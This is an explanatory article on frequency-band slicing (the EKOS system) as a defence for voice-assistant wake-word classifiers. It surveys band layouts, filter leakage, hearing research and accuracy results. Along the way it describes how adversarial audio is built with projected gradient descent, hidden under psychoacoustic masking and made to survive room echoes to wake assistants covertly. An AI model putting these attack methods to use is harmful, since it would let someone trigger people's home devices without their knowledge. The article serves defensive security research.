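# Frequency-band decomposition as a defence against adversarial audio

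## Adversarial audio and the idea of classifying slices of the spectrum

Adversarial audio is sound that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a computer classifies it wrongly. The altered recording is called an adversarial example, and the signal the attacker adds is called the perturbation. A listener may notice nothing, or hear a faint hiss, while the classifier outputs a word that nobody spoke. Frequency-band decomposition is a defence that splits speech into continuous ranges of frequencies, such as 700 to 1,700 Hz, gives different bands to different classifiers and takes a vote. The attacker then has to disturb more of the spectrum to change the result.

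*Towards More Robust Keyword Spotting for Voice Assistants* (Ahmed, Shumailov and colleagues, 2022) develops the idea most fully, in a system called EKOS (Ensemble for KeywOrd Spotting). EKOS protects only the recognition of the word that wakes a voice assistant.

### From waveform to keyword

Keyword spotting means finding a few set words in a stream of audio. *Deep Spoken Keyword Spotting* (López-Espejo, Tan and colleagues, 2021) explains that voice assistants use it to save computation. A small model can run all day on a phone or speaker, and the recogniser that transcribes whole sentences, which needs far more computation, starts only after the wake word. In commercial assistants, the device then sends the audio to a cloud model, which checks the keyword again and processes the command.

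The input is a waveform, a list of air-pressure readings called samples. At 16,000 samples a second, a common rate for speech, it can represent frequencies up to 8,000 Hz. Speech changes too quickly for a single spectrum of a whole word to be much use, so the software cuts the waveform into short overlapping frames, usually 20 to 40 milliseconds long, and computes the spectrum of each with a Fourier transform. *Representation Matters in Randomized Smoothing for Audio Classification* (Park, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2026) used frames of 400 samples starting every 160 samples, which is 25 milliseconds of sound every 10 milliseconds. At those settings, a one-second recording works out to 98 complete frames.

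The next step shrinks each spectrum. A bank of filters adds up the energy in ranges that are narrow at low frequencies and wide at high ones, following the mel scale, which approximates the resolution of human hearing. Park and colleagues kept 64 such sums per frame. The software takes the logarithm of each sum, and many systems then apply a discrete cosine transform, which turns the sums into mel-frequency cepstral coefficients, or MFCCs. With M filters and energies E₁ to E_M, coefficient n is, up to scaling,

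c_n = Σ log(E_m) · cos(πn(m − ½)/M), summed over m = 1 to M.

Every filter contributes to nearly every coefficient, so a disturbance in one narrow range of frequencies alters almost all the MFCCs of the frame. This makes the disturbance harder to contain. López-Espejo and colleagues note that neural networks do as well or better on the logarithmic sums without the cosine transform. EKOS uses MFCCs, and some of its networks treat the coefficients as parallel input channels, so even the first layer combines the whole frequency range.

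The frames go into a neural network, which gives each possible label a score between 0 and 1. Ahmed and colleagues trained theirs on 12 labels: ten command words such as "left" and "stop", plus "silence" and "unknown". A live system also has to combine scores over time. If successive windows of audio overlap, one word can be counted twice, and if they don't, a word can be split between two windows and score too low in both.

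### How an attacker computes the change

Write x for the original recording and δ for the perturbation. By the definition in Morimoto, Morita and Ono (2026), *Rectifying Adversarial Examples Using Their Vulnerabilities*, x + δ is an adversarial example if the classifier gives it a different label from x while the size of δ stays below a limit ε. An untargeted attack settles for any wrong label; a targeted attack aims at a particular one. Waking an assistant takes a targeted attack. If f is the keyword spotter, y the label of the wake word and ℓ a loss that shrinks as the output of f approaches y, the attacker's problem is to

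minimise ℓ(f(x + δ), y) subject to |δ_t| ≤ ε for every sample t.

The limit ε is called the perturbation budget. For example, if samples range from −1 to 1, a budget of 0.01 lets the attacker change each sample by up to a hundredth of full scale, which is 40 decibels below the maximum level. The budget limits the change to each sample but doesn't restrict the perturbation's frequencies, so an attacker can concentrate its energy in the parts of the spectrum where the classifier is weakest.

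Projected gradient descent (PGD) is the usual way to solve the problem. In plain steps:

1. Start from the original recording, or from a random point within the budget.
2. Run the recording through the network and compute the gradient, which gives, for each sample, the direction of change that would lower the loss.
3. Move every sample by the same small step in its own direction, up or down.
4. Wherever the total change now exceeds ε, cut it back to ε, and return to step 2.

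*Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition* (Qin, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) gives one round of this as δ ← clip_ε(δ − α · sign(∇ℓ)), where α is the step size and "clip" is the cutting back.

PGD's reputation rests largely on work by Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. They started PGD from 100,000 random points around individual test images and found that the runs ended at very similar losses. They therefore conjectured that no other attack relying only on gradients would do much better. Their evidence comes from two image datasets, so extending the conjecture to audio is an assumption, though a common one.

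PGD needs the model's gradient, so it suits a white-box attacker, who knows the model and its parameters. An attacker without that access can train a substitute model and hope that a perturbation made for it also works on the target, which is called transfer. Li, Qu and colleagues (2019) did this to Amazon's Alexa in *Adversarial Music*. They rebuilt its wake-word model from published descriptions, used PGD to tune the pitch and volume of synthetic guitar notes, and played the result near a real device. The device's F1 score, which reflects both missed wake words and false alarms, fell from 92.5% to 11.0%. The music kept Alexa from waking, which is the opposite of what the attacker in the EKOS study wants, but the attack worked through the air on a commercial product.

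Audio classifiers are still vulnerable to this family of attacks. Dettmer, Bosman and colleagues reported in *Audio Classification Models Are Vulnerable to Filter Perturbations* (ICASSP 2026) that two strong pretrained networks, published in 2020 and 2022, lost much of their accuracy on spoken commands under a version of PGD that could only turn frequency bands up or down.

### Hiding the perturbation and getting it across a room

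A cap on a perturbation's sample values is a poor predictor of whether people will hear it. A loud sound makes quieter sounds at nearby frequencies inaudible, an effect called frequency masking, which MP3 compression also exploits. Qin and colleagues used it to hide perturbations in speech. For each short window of the original recording, they computed a masking threshold, the level at each frequency below which a listener would not hear an added sound. They first found a small perturbation using the ordinary cap. Then they removed the cap and added a penalty to the loss wherever the perturbation exceeded the threshold, which shifted its energy to places where louder speech would mask it.

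All 1,000 recordings built this way produced the intended sentence when fed directly to Lingvo, a full speech recogniser. In a listening test, people reported background noise in 23% of the masked examples and 19% of the untouched originals, a difference that was not statistically significant. For an earlier attack that used only the cap, the figure was 66%.

Those files failed completely once the same researchers simulated a room. Sound from a loudspeaker reaches a microphone directly and again as echoes off walls and furniture. A room impulse response, written h, describes these echoes for one position of loudspeaker and microphone, and the microphone receives the convolution of the played sound with h. A perturbation that depends on exact sample values rarely survives this. The remedy is to optimise over many rooms at once:

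minimise the average over h of ℓ(f((x + δ) ∗ h), y), with the same cap on δ.

Qin and colleagues used 1,000 simulated rooms for the optimisation and another 100 for testing. The success rate in the test rooms rose from zero to a little over 60%, or about 50% with masking added. But listeners reported noise in 83% of the recordings that combined both techniques, compared with 6% of clean ones. Qin and colleagues also state that these examples worked only in simulated rooms and were not fully robust to real playback.

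Other attacks worked better over real loudspeakers. In *Imperio*, Schönherr, Eisenhofer and colleagues (2019) attacked an older, partly neural type of recogniser. They computed perturbations using only simulated rooms, and these worked over the air in different rooms, even where the microphone picked up only a reflection. Results were weaker against Wav2Vec2, a more modern recogniser. In *Over-the-air White-box Attack on the Wav2Vec Speech Recognition Neural Network*, Protopopov (2026) optimised over more than 700 simulated rooms and played each recording ten times from a portable speaker to a laptop. The best setting produced exactly the intended text in four of ten playbacks, but the recording took 11.5 hours to compute and still sounded noisy. Without the room simulation, the attack never succeeded. Ten playbacks of one recording are weak evidence, and a wake word is a much shorter target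 than a sentence, so attacks on keyword spotters could succeed more than 40% of the time.

### Waking an assistant on purpose and by accident

Ahmed and colleagues consider a remote attacker who never touches the device. The attacker embeds a perturbation in music or a video's soundtrack and gets people to play it at home, from a television or a streaming site. One recording can reach many households. If it wakes the assistant, the attacker can follow up with commands, and the assistant may control a garage door or have access to a bank account.

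The threat model assumes that this attacker has white-box knowledge of the keyword models and of EKOS itself. This allows an adaptive attack, one designed with full knowledge of the defence. The assumption is right because a defence that works only while its design stays secret gives little assurance. The threat model excludes ultrasound and laser attacks on the microphone hardware, which do not depend on a classifier's mistake in the same way.

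Assistants also wake by accident when ordinary talk or a television programme resembles the keyword. No one is manipulating the sound in these cases, but the device violates the speakers' privacy by uploading a conversation they did not mean to share. The second check in the cloud can cancel the activation, but only after the audio has left the house. When Ahmed and colleagues played phrases likely to confuse five Amazon Echo devices, the activations lasted a median of 6.33 seconds, and some lasted as long as 86 seconds.

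EKOS handles accidental errors by a vote among several devices in the home, each with its own microphone, position and, if the user wishes, network architecture. This requires no frequency slicing. The vote helps to the extent that the devices make different mistakes, and a chance resemblance that causes an error on a smart speaker may well not cause one on a phone. But an attacker's perturbation can target all the models together, and if they all use the same features, most of them may share a weakness.

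### Classifiers that receive only part of the spectrum

An attacker can fool a full-band model through any frequency it receives, so one defence is to give each classifier only some of the bands. Suppose a filter g passes only certain bands to a classifier before it computes its features. Filtering is linear, so g ∗ (x + δ) = g ∗ x + g ∗ δ, and the only part of the perturbation that reaches the classifier is g ∗ δ, the part inside its bands. If that part is zero, the classifier gives the same output as on clean audio. Speech tolerates this filtering fairly well because a voiced sound has a fundamental frequency and many harmonics at multiples of it, and information about the word recurs across them. Several classifiers with different filters can therefore each identify the word with decent accuracy, and an attacker who wants to control the majority vote has to place a working perturbation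 in the bands of more than half of them. The attack is still possible, but it requires a larger perturbation, which someone is more likely to hear.

EKOS applies the idea by using six bands between 0 and 8,000 Hz and giving each classifier one low band and one high band. Ahmed and colleagues, from the University of Wisconsin–Madison, the University of Cambridge, the University of Toronto and the Vector Institute, presented it at the USENIX Security Symposium in August 2022 and tested it on compact keyword networks from 2019. They write in the abstract that the design will "provably force the adversary to modify more of the frequency spectrum", but their argument in the body of the paper holds only if the classifiers' gradients are linearly independent. Otherwise, one perturbation may fool several classifiers together.

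The paper describes two trade-offs in choosing filters, one in their width and the other in their overlap. A narrow filter forces the attacker to concentrate the perturbation in a small range of frequencies, where it is harder to hide, but it also removes more of the speech and so lowers clean accuracy, the share of unattacked recordings that the system classifies correctly. If all the filters pass some common band, the attacker can affect every classifier with one perturbation in that band. If the filters don't overlap at all, fewer distinct filters are possible, and the attacker can build a separate perturbation for each band and add them together.

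## How speech is split into overlapping bands and slices

Both trade-offs depend on the cut-off frequencies, which EKOS fixes before training. Its six bands stop at 8,000 Hz, the limit set by the recordings' sampling rate. *Speech Commands* (2018) describes the public collection they come from, which consists of clips at 16,000 samples a second, each up to one second long and containing one word spoken into a phone or laptop. Ahmed and colleagues trained and tested their models on a release with about 65,000 of these clips.

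### Six bands, narrow at the bottom

| Band | Range (Hz) | Width (Hz) | Share of the mel scale (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0–750 | 750 | 29% |
| 2 | 700–1,700 | 1,000 | 21% |
| 3 | 1,650–2,900 | 1,250 | 17% |
| 4 | 2,850–4,350 | 1,500 | 14% |
| 5 | 4,300–6,050 | 1,750 | 12% |
| 6 | 6,000–8,000 | 2,000 | 10% |

Each band is 250 Hz wider than the one below it, and neighbouring bands share 50 Hz, called the edge overlap. The low bands are narrower because low frequencies give a listener or classifier more information about a word than an equally wide range of higher frequencies. With six equal bands, the lowest would run to 1,333 Hz and hold far more of the useful information than the highest. Ahmed and colleagues say they followed the same reasoning as the mel scale.

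The last column shows how far they followed it. Nielsen and Tan (2022), in *Leveraging Domain Features for Detecting Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Speech Recognition*, give the scale as

mel(f) = 1125 · ln(1 + f/700),

which puts 8,000 Hz at 2,835 mel. On a true mel division every band would have the same share. In EKOS, band 1 covers nearly three times as much of the scale as band 6, so the widths are a compromise between equal hertz and equal mel.

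Nielsen and Tan also describe the gammatone filter bank, a model of the ear's filters. Its spacing follows the equivalent rectangular bandwidth (ERB), the width of an ideal filter that would pass as much power as the ear's filter at the same frequency. For a frequency f in hertz, ERB(f) = f/9.26 + 24.7, which gives 133 Hz at 1,000 Hz and 457 Hz at 4,000 Hz. The next table shows the edges of six bands without overlap under each rule. The edges are calculated and rounded to 10 Hz, except in the EKOS row, which uses the midpoint of each overlap between neighbouring bands.

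| Spacing | Edges between the six bands (Hz) | Lowest band (Hz) | Highest band (Hz) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 1,330; 2,670; 4,000; 5,330; 6,670 | 1,330 | 1,330 |
| EKOS | 725; 1,675; 2,875; 4,325; 6,025 | 725 | 1,975 |
| Mel | 370; 920; 1,770; 3,060; 5,020 | 370 | 2,980 |
| Gammatone | 190; 530; 1,140; 2,260; 4,300 | 190 | 3,700 |

Gammatone spacing would suit this defence badly because its lowest band would hold only one harmonic of many male voices and its highest would cover almost half the spectrum. Mel spacing is a stronger alternative, since it would give every classifier about the same number of mel channels. However, the classifiers might still receive unequal amounts of information about the word, and Ahmed and colleagues report results only for their own layout, with and without small shifts of the cut-offs.

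Some evidence also suggests that the best frequency spacing for recognising words is a poor one for exposing attacks. Nielsen and Tan trained networks to detect adversarial examples using several kinds of feature. When they trained on white-box attacks and tested on attacks made without access to the model, mel features scored 0.576 on a measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Linear features scored 0.692, and reversed mel features, which have fine resolution at high frequencies, scored 0.946. They suggest that perturbations stand out at high frequencies because speech has little energy there. Detection is a different task from slicing, but the observation is relevant to bands 5 and 6, because a faint perturbation may be enough to mislead a classifier that relies on faint speech.

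### Nine slicing filters

Each slicing filter joins one of the three low bands to one of the three high bands, which gives nine pairs out of the fifteen that six bands allow. The design leaves out pairs of two low bands, which would take a large part of the useful speech, and pairs of two high bands, which would get little of it. In the notation of Ahmed and colleagues, a filter is

g = w[s_l, e_l] + w[s_h, e_h],

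where w is a rectangular window, equal to 1 between its start and end frequencies and 0 elsewhere, and the subscripts stand for the low and the high band. The amounts that the nine filters pass follow from the band edges:

| Filter | Passes (Hz) | Share of 8,000 Hz | Share of the mel scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1,4) | 2,250 | 28% | 43% |
| (1,5) | 2,500 | 31% | 41% |
| (1,6) | 2,750 | 34% | 39% |
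| (2,4) | 2,500 | 31% | 35% |
| (2,5) | 2,750 | 34% | 33% |
| (2,6) | 3,000 | 38% | 32% |
| (3,4) | 2,700 | 34% | 30% |
| (3,5) | 3,000 | 38% | 29% |
| (3,6) | 3,250 | 41% | 27% |

Ranking the filters by bandwidth in hertz is misleading. By these calculations, filter (1,4) passes the least spectrum in hertz but the largest share of the mel scale. Filter (3,6) passes the most hertz, but a classifier behind it receives the fewest mel channels.

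The other oddity is filter (3,4). Bands 3 and 4 overlap between 2,850 and 2,900 Hz, so the filter passes one unbroken range from 1,650 to 4,350 Hz. This range is 2,700 Hz wide, 50 Hz less than the sum of the two bands' widths. Taken literally, the formula also adds the two windows in the overlap, which doubles the amplitude there. A sensible implementation would cap the gain at 1, but the paper doesn't mention this.

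### A separate model for each slice

A device applies the slicing filter to the audio its microphone picks up, including room echoes, and passes the slice to a network trained on that slice. EKOS needs a separate trained model for each pairing of filter and architecture. Its accuracy tests use four architectures, so nine filters require 36 models. All four architectures come from the code for *Temporal Convolution for Real-time Keyword Spotting on Mobile Devices* (Choi, Seo and colleagues, 2019).

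The networks are small, even for a phone. Based on the parameter counts in Choi and colleagues, one set of four models has about 409,000 parameters and all 36 models have about 3.7 million, or 15 megabytes at four bytes each. Where storage is limited, Ahmed and colleagues allow a device to store only the smallest architecture, TC-ResNet8, which takes nine models and about 2.4 megabytes. Training is the larger burden, since changing a cut-off means retraining every model whose slice it changes.

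Putting different filters in front of a single full-band model would work poorly, because the model is trained on words with all their frequencies present. A slicing filter removes around two thirds of the spectrum, so the resulting features lie far from anything in the training data. Because MFCCs mix the mel channels, the missing bands alter nearly all 40 coefficients of each frame, which affects every part of the network.

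Even a model trained on slices can lose accuracy when the slices change. In one simulation, Ahmed and colleagues gave a voice assistant four microphones, each with its own TC-ResNet8 model, and combined the models' outputs by vote. Randomly moving the cut-offs by up to 200 Hz at run time lowered clean accuracy from 91.3% to 77.0%. A full-band model should lose much more accuracy when most of the spectrum is removed from its input, because that mismatch is larger. For the same reason, Ahmed's team left slicing out of their tests on Amazon Echo devices, whose built-in models had never been trained on slices.

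### The word "yes" through filter (1,5)

Suppose a man with a fundamental frequency of 120 Hz says "yes". His vowel has harmonics at every multiple of 120 Hz, 66 of them below 8,000 Hz. Filter (1,5) keeps the lowest six, up to 720 Hz, and another fifteen between 4,320 and 6,000 Hz. It removes the other 45, along with the vowel's second resonance, which is somewhere near 2,000 Hz and helps distinguish the vowel from the one in "go". The final "s" is a hiss with no harmonics and much of its energy at high frequencies, so band 5 keeps a substantial part of it. The slice therefore preserves the rhythm of the word, with a voiced sound at the bottom of the spectrum followed by a hiss near the top.

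Filtering changes the recording's content but not its length. A one-second clip still has 16,000 samples, and TC-ResNet8 still receives 98 frames of 40 coefficients, taken from 30-millisecond windows that start every 10 milliseconds. In an illustrative bank of 40 mel filters between 0 and 8,000 Hz, about 16 filters keep their energy, eleven in band 1 and five in band 5. Two more at the edges of the slice keep part of it, and the other 22 are empty.

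The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so the software must apply a minimum value before taking the logarithm. The audio code of Open Secura, an open-source project, sets this floor at 0.01, whose natural logarithm is about −4.6. Each empty channel would then have the value −4.6 in every frame. The cosine transform spreads these constants over the coefficients. By the MFCC formula, the 22 empty channels add about 44 to coefficient 2, before any scaling, in every frame of every recording. A network trained on this slice learns to discount the offset and use the remaining variation, but a full-band network has not been trained on inputs with this offset.

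The trained network then scores each of its 12 labels. If "yes" scores highest, the device sends that label, without the scores, to the main assistant as one vote. A model behind filter (3,6) would receive the same word without its fundamental and with a different part of the hiss, and might well output "unknown". Using only one slice lowers accuracy on clean audio somewhat, and the vote has to make up for that loss.

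The limits of a network's mel filter bank also affect how much of bands 5 and 6 it receives. Choi and colleagues don't give their filter bank's top frequency. Open Secura's code and the keyword spotter in Silicon Labs' *keyword spotting numbers* both use 125 to 7,500 Hz, which would remove the top quarter of band 6 and the bottom sixth of band 1. A top frequency of 4,000 Hz would remove bands 5 and 6 completely and leave six of the nine slices with only a single low band, so this setting is worth checking first when rebuilding EKOS.

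### Real filters leak

The rectangular window in the formula is an ideal. A filter that passes everything up to 750 Hz and nothing beyond needs a response infinitely long in time, so every practical filter acting on a waveform has a roll-off, a range over which its gain falls gradually. Take a fifth-order Butterworth low-pass filter, a common choice, with its cut-off at 750 Hz. Its gain at frequency f is

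|H(f)| = 1 / √(1 + (f/750)¹⁰),

which comes to 71% of the amplitude at 750 Hz, 59% at 800 Hz and 23% at 1,000 Hz. A classifier that should hear only band 1 would still hear a good part of band 2. An edge overlap of 50 Hz means little with such a filter, because the real overlap is several hundred hertz wide.

Sharper filters have longer responses. By the usual design rule for filters with a Hamming window, a roll-off of 50 Hz at 16,000 samples a second needs about 1,056 coefficients. These span 66 milliseconds, more than twice the length of one analysis frame, so the filter smears short sounds such as the "t" in "stop".

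Because the features are logarithmic, leakage matters more than one would expect from the filter's gain. If a filter weakens a band by 50 decibels, the natural logarithm of that band's energy falls by 11.5, but its variation from frame to frame stays the same size. Unless background noise or the floor covers this variation, a network can learn to use the "removed" band, and an attacker can then use it too. The argument for slicing assumes that the perturbation outside the slice has no effect. A leaky filter weakens that argument without any visible loss of clean accuracy, and may even raise it.

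Masking a spectrogram avoids most of this. The software computes the Fourier transform of each frame and sets every frequency outside the slice to exactly zero, leaving nothing there for the logarithm to bring back. Some leakage remains because a short frame blurs frequencies. With 30-millisecond frames, the transform has one value every 33 Hz, and the common Hann window spreads a pure tone about 67 Hz to either side. A tone at 780 Hz, outside band 1, therefore puts energy into the value at 733 Hz, inside it. The edge overlap of 50 Hz covers only two of these values.

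A mask also works with only one way of computing features, whereas a filter on the waveform works in front of any network. DS-CNN-M, another of the four EKOS architectures, uses 40-millisecond windows and ten coefficients per frame in the implementation by Choi and colleagues, so it needs its own mask.

Ahmed and colleagues apply the filters to the spectrogram when they define the bands, but convolve the filter with the microphone signal when they describe the running system. They do not specify the filter type, order or roll-off. Ahmed's doctoral thesis, *Trustworthy User-Machine Interactions* (2024), repeats the bands and the rectangular window but adds no detail about the filtering.

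The public code doesn't confirm which filter was used for the published results either. The GitHub account wi-pi lists a repository called EKOS, last updated on 16 September 2022, but it may contain no filtering code. The listing shows no programming language, and the paper links to the repository for a dataset of Amazon wake words. Without knowing the filter, we can't tell how much of each neighbouring band reached the classifiers.

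## Filter width and accuracy on clean speech

Ahmed and colleagues expect narrower filters to make a perturbation harder to hide but also to reduce accuracy on clean speech. If an attack needs the same total power whatever the filter's width, squeezing that power from 8,000 Hz into 2,500 Hz would raise its level at each frequency by 10 · log₁₀(8,000/2,500), or 5.1 decibels. Squeezing it into 1,000 Hz would raise the level by 9.0 decibels. Masking depends on how loud the perturbation is compared with speech at nearby frequencies, so a 5-decibel increase can make an inaudible perturbation audible. The perturbation budget barely limits this concentration of power, because it caps the change to each sample. A pure tone that just reaches the cap has only 3 decibels less power than the strongest broadband signal under the same cap.

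The assumption of equal power could easily be wrong. A classifier that receives less of the word may have a smaller margin between the right answer and the next best, in which case a weaker perturbation would fool it. The position of the band also matters, because speech is loud below about 3,000 Hz and masks a good deal there, but is often faint above 4,000 Hz. Every EKOS slice includes a high band, but an attacker who can fool the classifier through the low band alone does not need to perturb the high one.

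### What recurs across the spectrum of a word

Slicing works only if part of the spectrum is enough to identify a word. Ahmed and colleagues say it should be, because speech "carries replicas of the same content (i.e., a word) at different frequency components", namely harmonics. Phonetics supports their conclusion, though not the reason they give for it.

The pitch of a voice sets the frequencies of its harmonics. The resonances of the throat and mouth, called formants, determine how strong each harmonic is. A singer can hold the vowel of "go" on any note, and people can understand a whisper, which has no harmonics, but moving the formants changes the vowel. The harmonics in band 4 therefore repeat the pitch information in band 1 but not the information about the vowel.

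Vowel identity depends mostly on the two lowest formants. In an adult man's voice, these lie very roughly at 250 to 800 Hz and 800 to 2,400 Hz. The three low bands of EKOS divide this range. Each slicing filter passes only one low band, so for most vowels its classifier receives only one of the two formants. The open vowel of "stop" is an exception in many voices, because both of its formants fall in or near band 2.

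Many consonants depend on noise instead. The "f" in "off" is weaker than the "s" in "yes" and spreads over a wider range of frequencies. An "n" is mainly a low murmur, much of it below 500 Hz, so "no" and "go" are hard to tell apart in some slices. The two words share a vowel, but "no" begins with the murmur and "go" with a short burst. A classifier behind filter (1,6) receives the murmur, while one behind filter (3,6) has to rely on the burst and the first moments of the vowel.

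Timing does recur across the spectrum. The silence before the "p" of "stop" occurs in every band, and the word's loudness rises and falls at about the same moments everywhere. Healy and Warren point out in *Intelligibility of temporal information extracted from narrow-band sentences* that people can understand sentences through narrow bands even though the changing loudness within such a band contains little spectral information. Keyword spotting is also easy by the standards of speech recognition. Choosing among 12 equally likely labels takes log₂ 12, or 3.6 bits, so several different sets of partial cues may be enough. The slices are more like incomplete pieces of evidence about the same word than copies of it.

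### How much of the spectrum listeners need

In the 1910s, Harvey Fletcher began measuring how filtering affects the recognition of telephone speech. Allen's (1994) review of that work explains that Fletcher used "articulation" for the probability of recognising nonsense sounds and "intelligibility" for the probability of recognising real words. Nonsense syllables keep a listener from guessing. In 1919 Fletcher found a way to transform articulation scores for filtered speech so that the contributions of different frequencies add up to a total, called the articulation index.

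The lecture *Human Speech Recognition* (2004) gives the transformation as

A = log(e) / log(0.015),

where e is the share of sounds that listeners get wrong and 0.015 is the error that remains when they have the whole spectrum. Since A adds across bands, errors multiply:

e = e_L · e_H,

with e_L the error from the low band alone and e_H the error from the high band alone. If people miss 10 sounds in 100 through the low band and 20 through the high band, the rule predicts that they will miss only 2 with both.

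Solving the formula for the error rate gives e = 0.015^A, where A is the articulation index, and this predicts how errors rise as a filter narrows. A band with half of the articulation index would produce 12% errors, and a band with a quarter of it 35%. If a filter's share of the mel scale approximates its share of the index, which is a rough assumption, listeners would misidentify between 16% and 32% of nonsense sounds, depending on which of the nine EKOS filters was used.

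Sentences remain intelligible through much narrower filters. In *Spectral redundancy*, Warren, Riener and colleagues (1995) played 100 everyday sentences to each of 420 listeners, in 21 groups of 20. Each group heard only one kind of filtering. With a single band one third of an octave wide, listeners repeated about 95% of the key words correctly when the band was centred on 1,100, 1,500 or 2,100 Hz. At 1,500 Hz, the band has a calculated nominal width of 347 Hz. Even with a band one twentieth of an octave wide centred on 1,500 Hz, listeners identified 77% of the words by the end of the session.

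Third-octave bands at the extremes of the spectrum did much worse alone, with 23% at 370 Hz and 24% at 6,000 Hz. Together they gave 78%, well above the sum of the two scores. Fletcher's rule, which concerns nonsense sounds, would predict 41%. Listeners still scored 76% when each band went to a different ear, so they must have combined the bands after the ears had processed them separately.

This result is the best argument from hearing research for the way EKOS builds its slices. Filters (1,5) and (1,6) join much the same regions as Warren's pair, and the network receives both bands before it classifies the audio. If each band had its own classifier and EKOS combined only the labels, it would lose the information in the joint pattern.

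Timing experiments also suggest that the bands do not each hold a copy of the words. Silipo, Greenberg and Arai (1999), in *Temporal constraints on speech intelligibility as deduced from exceedingly sparse spectral representations*, reduced sentences to four third-octave bands, which together gave about 85% intelligibility. Intelligibility fell steadily as they shifted the two middle bands 25 to 250 milliseconds out of step with the others. If each band held a copy of the words, small delays should do little harm.

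The nominal widths in these experiments make speech look more redundant than it is. Warren and colleagues used filters that fell off at 96 decibels per octave, and they note that usable information may remain down to 30 decibels below the peak. By that measure, the third-octave band at 1,500 Hz extends from about 1,080 to 2,090 Hz, as wide as band 2 of EKOS, and the twentieth-octave band covers about 550 Hz.

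Bashford, Warren and Lenz (2010), in *When noise vocoding can improve the intelligibility of sub-critical band speech*, removed this ambiguity with much steeper filters. They kept 16 nearly rectangular bands at third-octave intervals from 250 to 8,000 Hz. Intelligibility was almost perfect when each band was 4% as wide as its centre frequency (about 1,500 Hz of spectrum in total) and almost zero at 0.5% (about 190 Hz). The 1,500 Hz is less than any EKOS slice passes, but it is spread across the whole range of speech, so the position of the frequencies a filter passes can matter as much as their total width.

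These scores don't transfer directly to keywords, because a sentence helps the listener guess the words in it. In *Intelligibility of bandpass-filtered speech*, Stickney and Assmann (1997) repeated part of the experiment with narrow filters modelled on the ear's own. Listeners' accuracy on filtered words was 20 points lower in unpredictable sentences than in predictable ones, and another 23 points lower for isolated words. Without filtering, scores exceeded 94% in all three conditions. EKOS has to recognise isolated words, the hardest condition, but it chooses from a short list that those listeners didn't have.

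### Recognisers that work on separate bands

Warren and colleagues mention in a note that the same sentences remained over 98% intelligible when listeners heard only the frequencies below 1,100 Hz or only those above 1,700 Hz. They suggest that speech recognisers might benefit from processing low and high frequencies separately and then comparing the results.

Two groups presented recognisers of roughly this kind the following year. Bourlard and Dupont (1996), in *A new ASR approach based on independent processing and recombination*, divided the spectrum into a few sub-bands, ran a separate recogniser on each and merged their scores for each unit of speech. Their preliminary results on clean speech were at least comparable to a full-band recogniser's. Hermansky, Timberwala and Pavel (1996), in *Towards ASR on partially corrupted speech*, were inspired by Fletcher and designed their recogniser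 for noise that affects only part of the spectrum. They report that using separate bands can reduce the error rate by a factor of ten in such noise.

Later tests found that processing sub-bands independently lowered accuracy on clean speech, according to *Multi-Stream Adaptive Evidence Combination for Noise Robust ASR* (Morris, Hagen and colleagues, 2000). The paper's remedy was to treat every combination of bands as a separate stream. Six bands have 63 such combinations, of which EKOS uses nine. This remedy fits the listening results, since a recogniser for a combination can use patterns that run across its bands.

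In 2010, Yousafzai, Cvetković and Sollich tried much narrower bands in *Subband Acoustic Waveform Front-End for Robust Speech Recognition Using Support Vector Machines*. They divided 100-millisecond pieces of speech into 16 bands, each 500 Hz wide at their sampling rate. Each band had its own classifiers, which used the filtered waveform and its changing energy instead of MFCCs. A second layer then learned how much weight to give each band for each pair of speech sounds.

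The task was to assign each piece to one of 48 classes of sound. The band classifiers did better than ordinary MFCC classifiers when the speech was less than 12 decibels louder than the added noise. Across the noise levels tested, their average advantage was 8.7% in white noise and 4.5% in pink noise, which is stronger at low frequencies. With less noise, the MFCC classifiers were better, though Yousafzai and colleagues had found earlier that combining the two types could give better results than either one alone.

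Across these systems, separate bands help when noise ruins part of the spectrum but tend to reduce accuracy somewhat when the speech is clean. An adversarial perturbation is harder to handle than noise, because the attacker chooses which bands to disturb. The evidence about clean speech still applies to EKOS, and it suggests that splitting the spectrum should measurably reduce accuracy on clean speech.

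### Clean accuracy in EKOS

Ahmed and colleagues tested 3,081 clips from the public collection of command words. They gave the clips directly to their full-band models, then simulated playing the clips in rooms of random size, with the loudspeaker and microphones placed at random. The table also includes the four-microphone simulation mentioned earlier, in which every model received a slice. All figures are percentages of clips classified correctly.

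| Architecture | Direct audio, full band | One device in a room, full band | Four devices in a room, full band | Four microphones on one device, sliced | Same, with cut-offs shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DS-CNN-M | 94.6 | 82.5 | 84.0 | 89.2 | 74.8 |
| TC-ResNet2D8 | 96.9 | 84.6 | 86.5 | 90.2 | 85.7 |
| TC-ResNet14 | 96.4 | 91.7 | 93.4 | 92.1 | 78.6 |
| TC-ResNet8 | 96.5 | 93.0 | 94.6 | 91.3 | 77.0 |
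| Random mix | – | – | 94.6 | 89.2 | 79.2 |

Room echoes alone lower accuracy by 3.5 to 12.2 points, depending on the architecture. Any loss from slicing is additional and may well be smaller.

In the simulation with separate devices, a vote among five sliced models was about 6 percentage points more accurate than one sliced model. Ahmed and colleagues describe this as a 50% reduction in errors. The two figures imply that a single sliced model was right about 88% of the time and a group of five about 94%. Voting recovers accuracy because models with different slices tend to miss different words. A single sliced model also made fewer errors than Fletcher's formula would suggest, which is unsurprising because the classifier has only 12 labels.

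Ahmed and colleagues conclude that five or more sliced models reach the accuracy of models without slicing, but the table gives reason for caution. Compared with four full-band models, the sliced models scored 3.3 and 1.4 points lower for TC-ResNet8 and TC-ResNet14, but 5.2 and 3.7 points higher for the other two architectures. Removing two thirds of the spectrum is unlikely to help a network recognise words, so something else must have differed between the experiments. The most likely cause is training. The sliced models may, for instance, have trained on more recordings with simulated echoes, but the paper lacks the detail to settle this. Microphone spacing doesn't explain the higher scores, since sliced models on separate devices did slightly better still.

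The loss of accuracy on clean speech from slicing therefore remains unknown. Measuring it would require training the same architectures in the same way and testing them in the same rooms, with the filter as the only difference.

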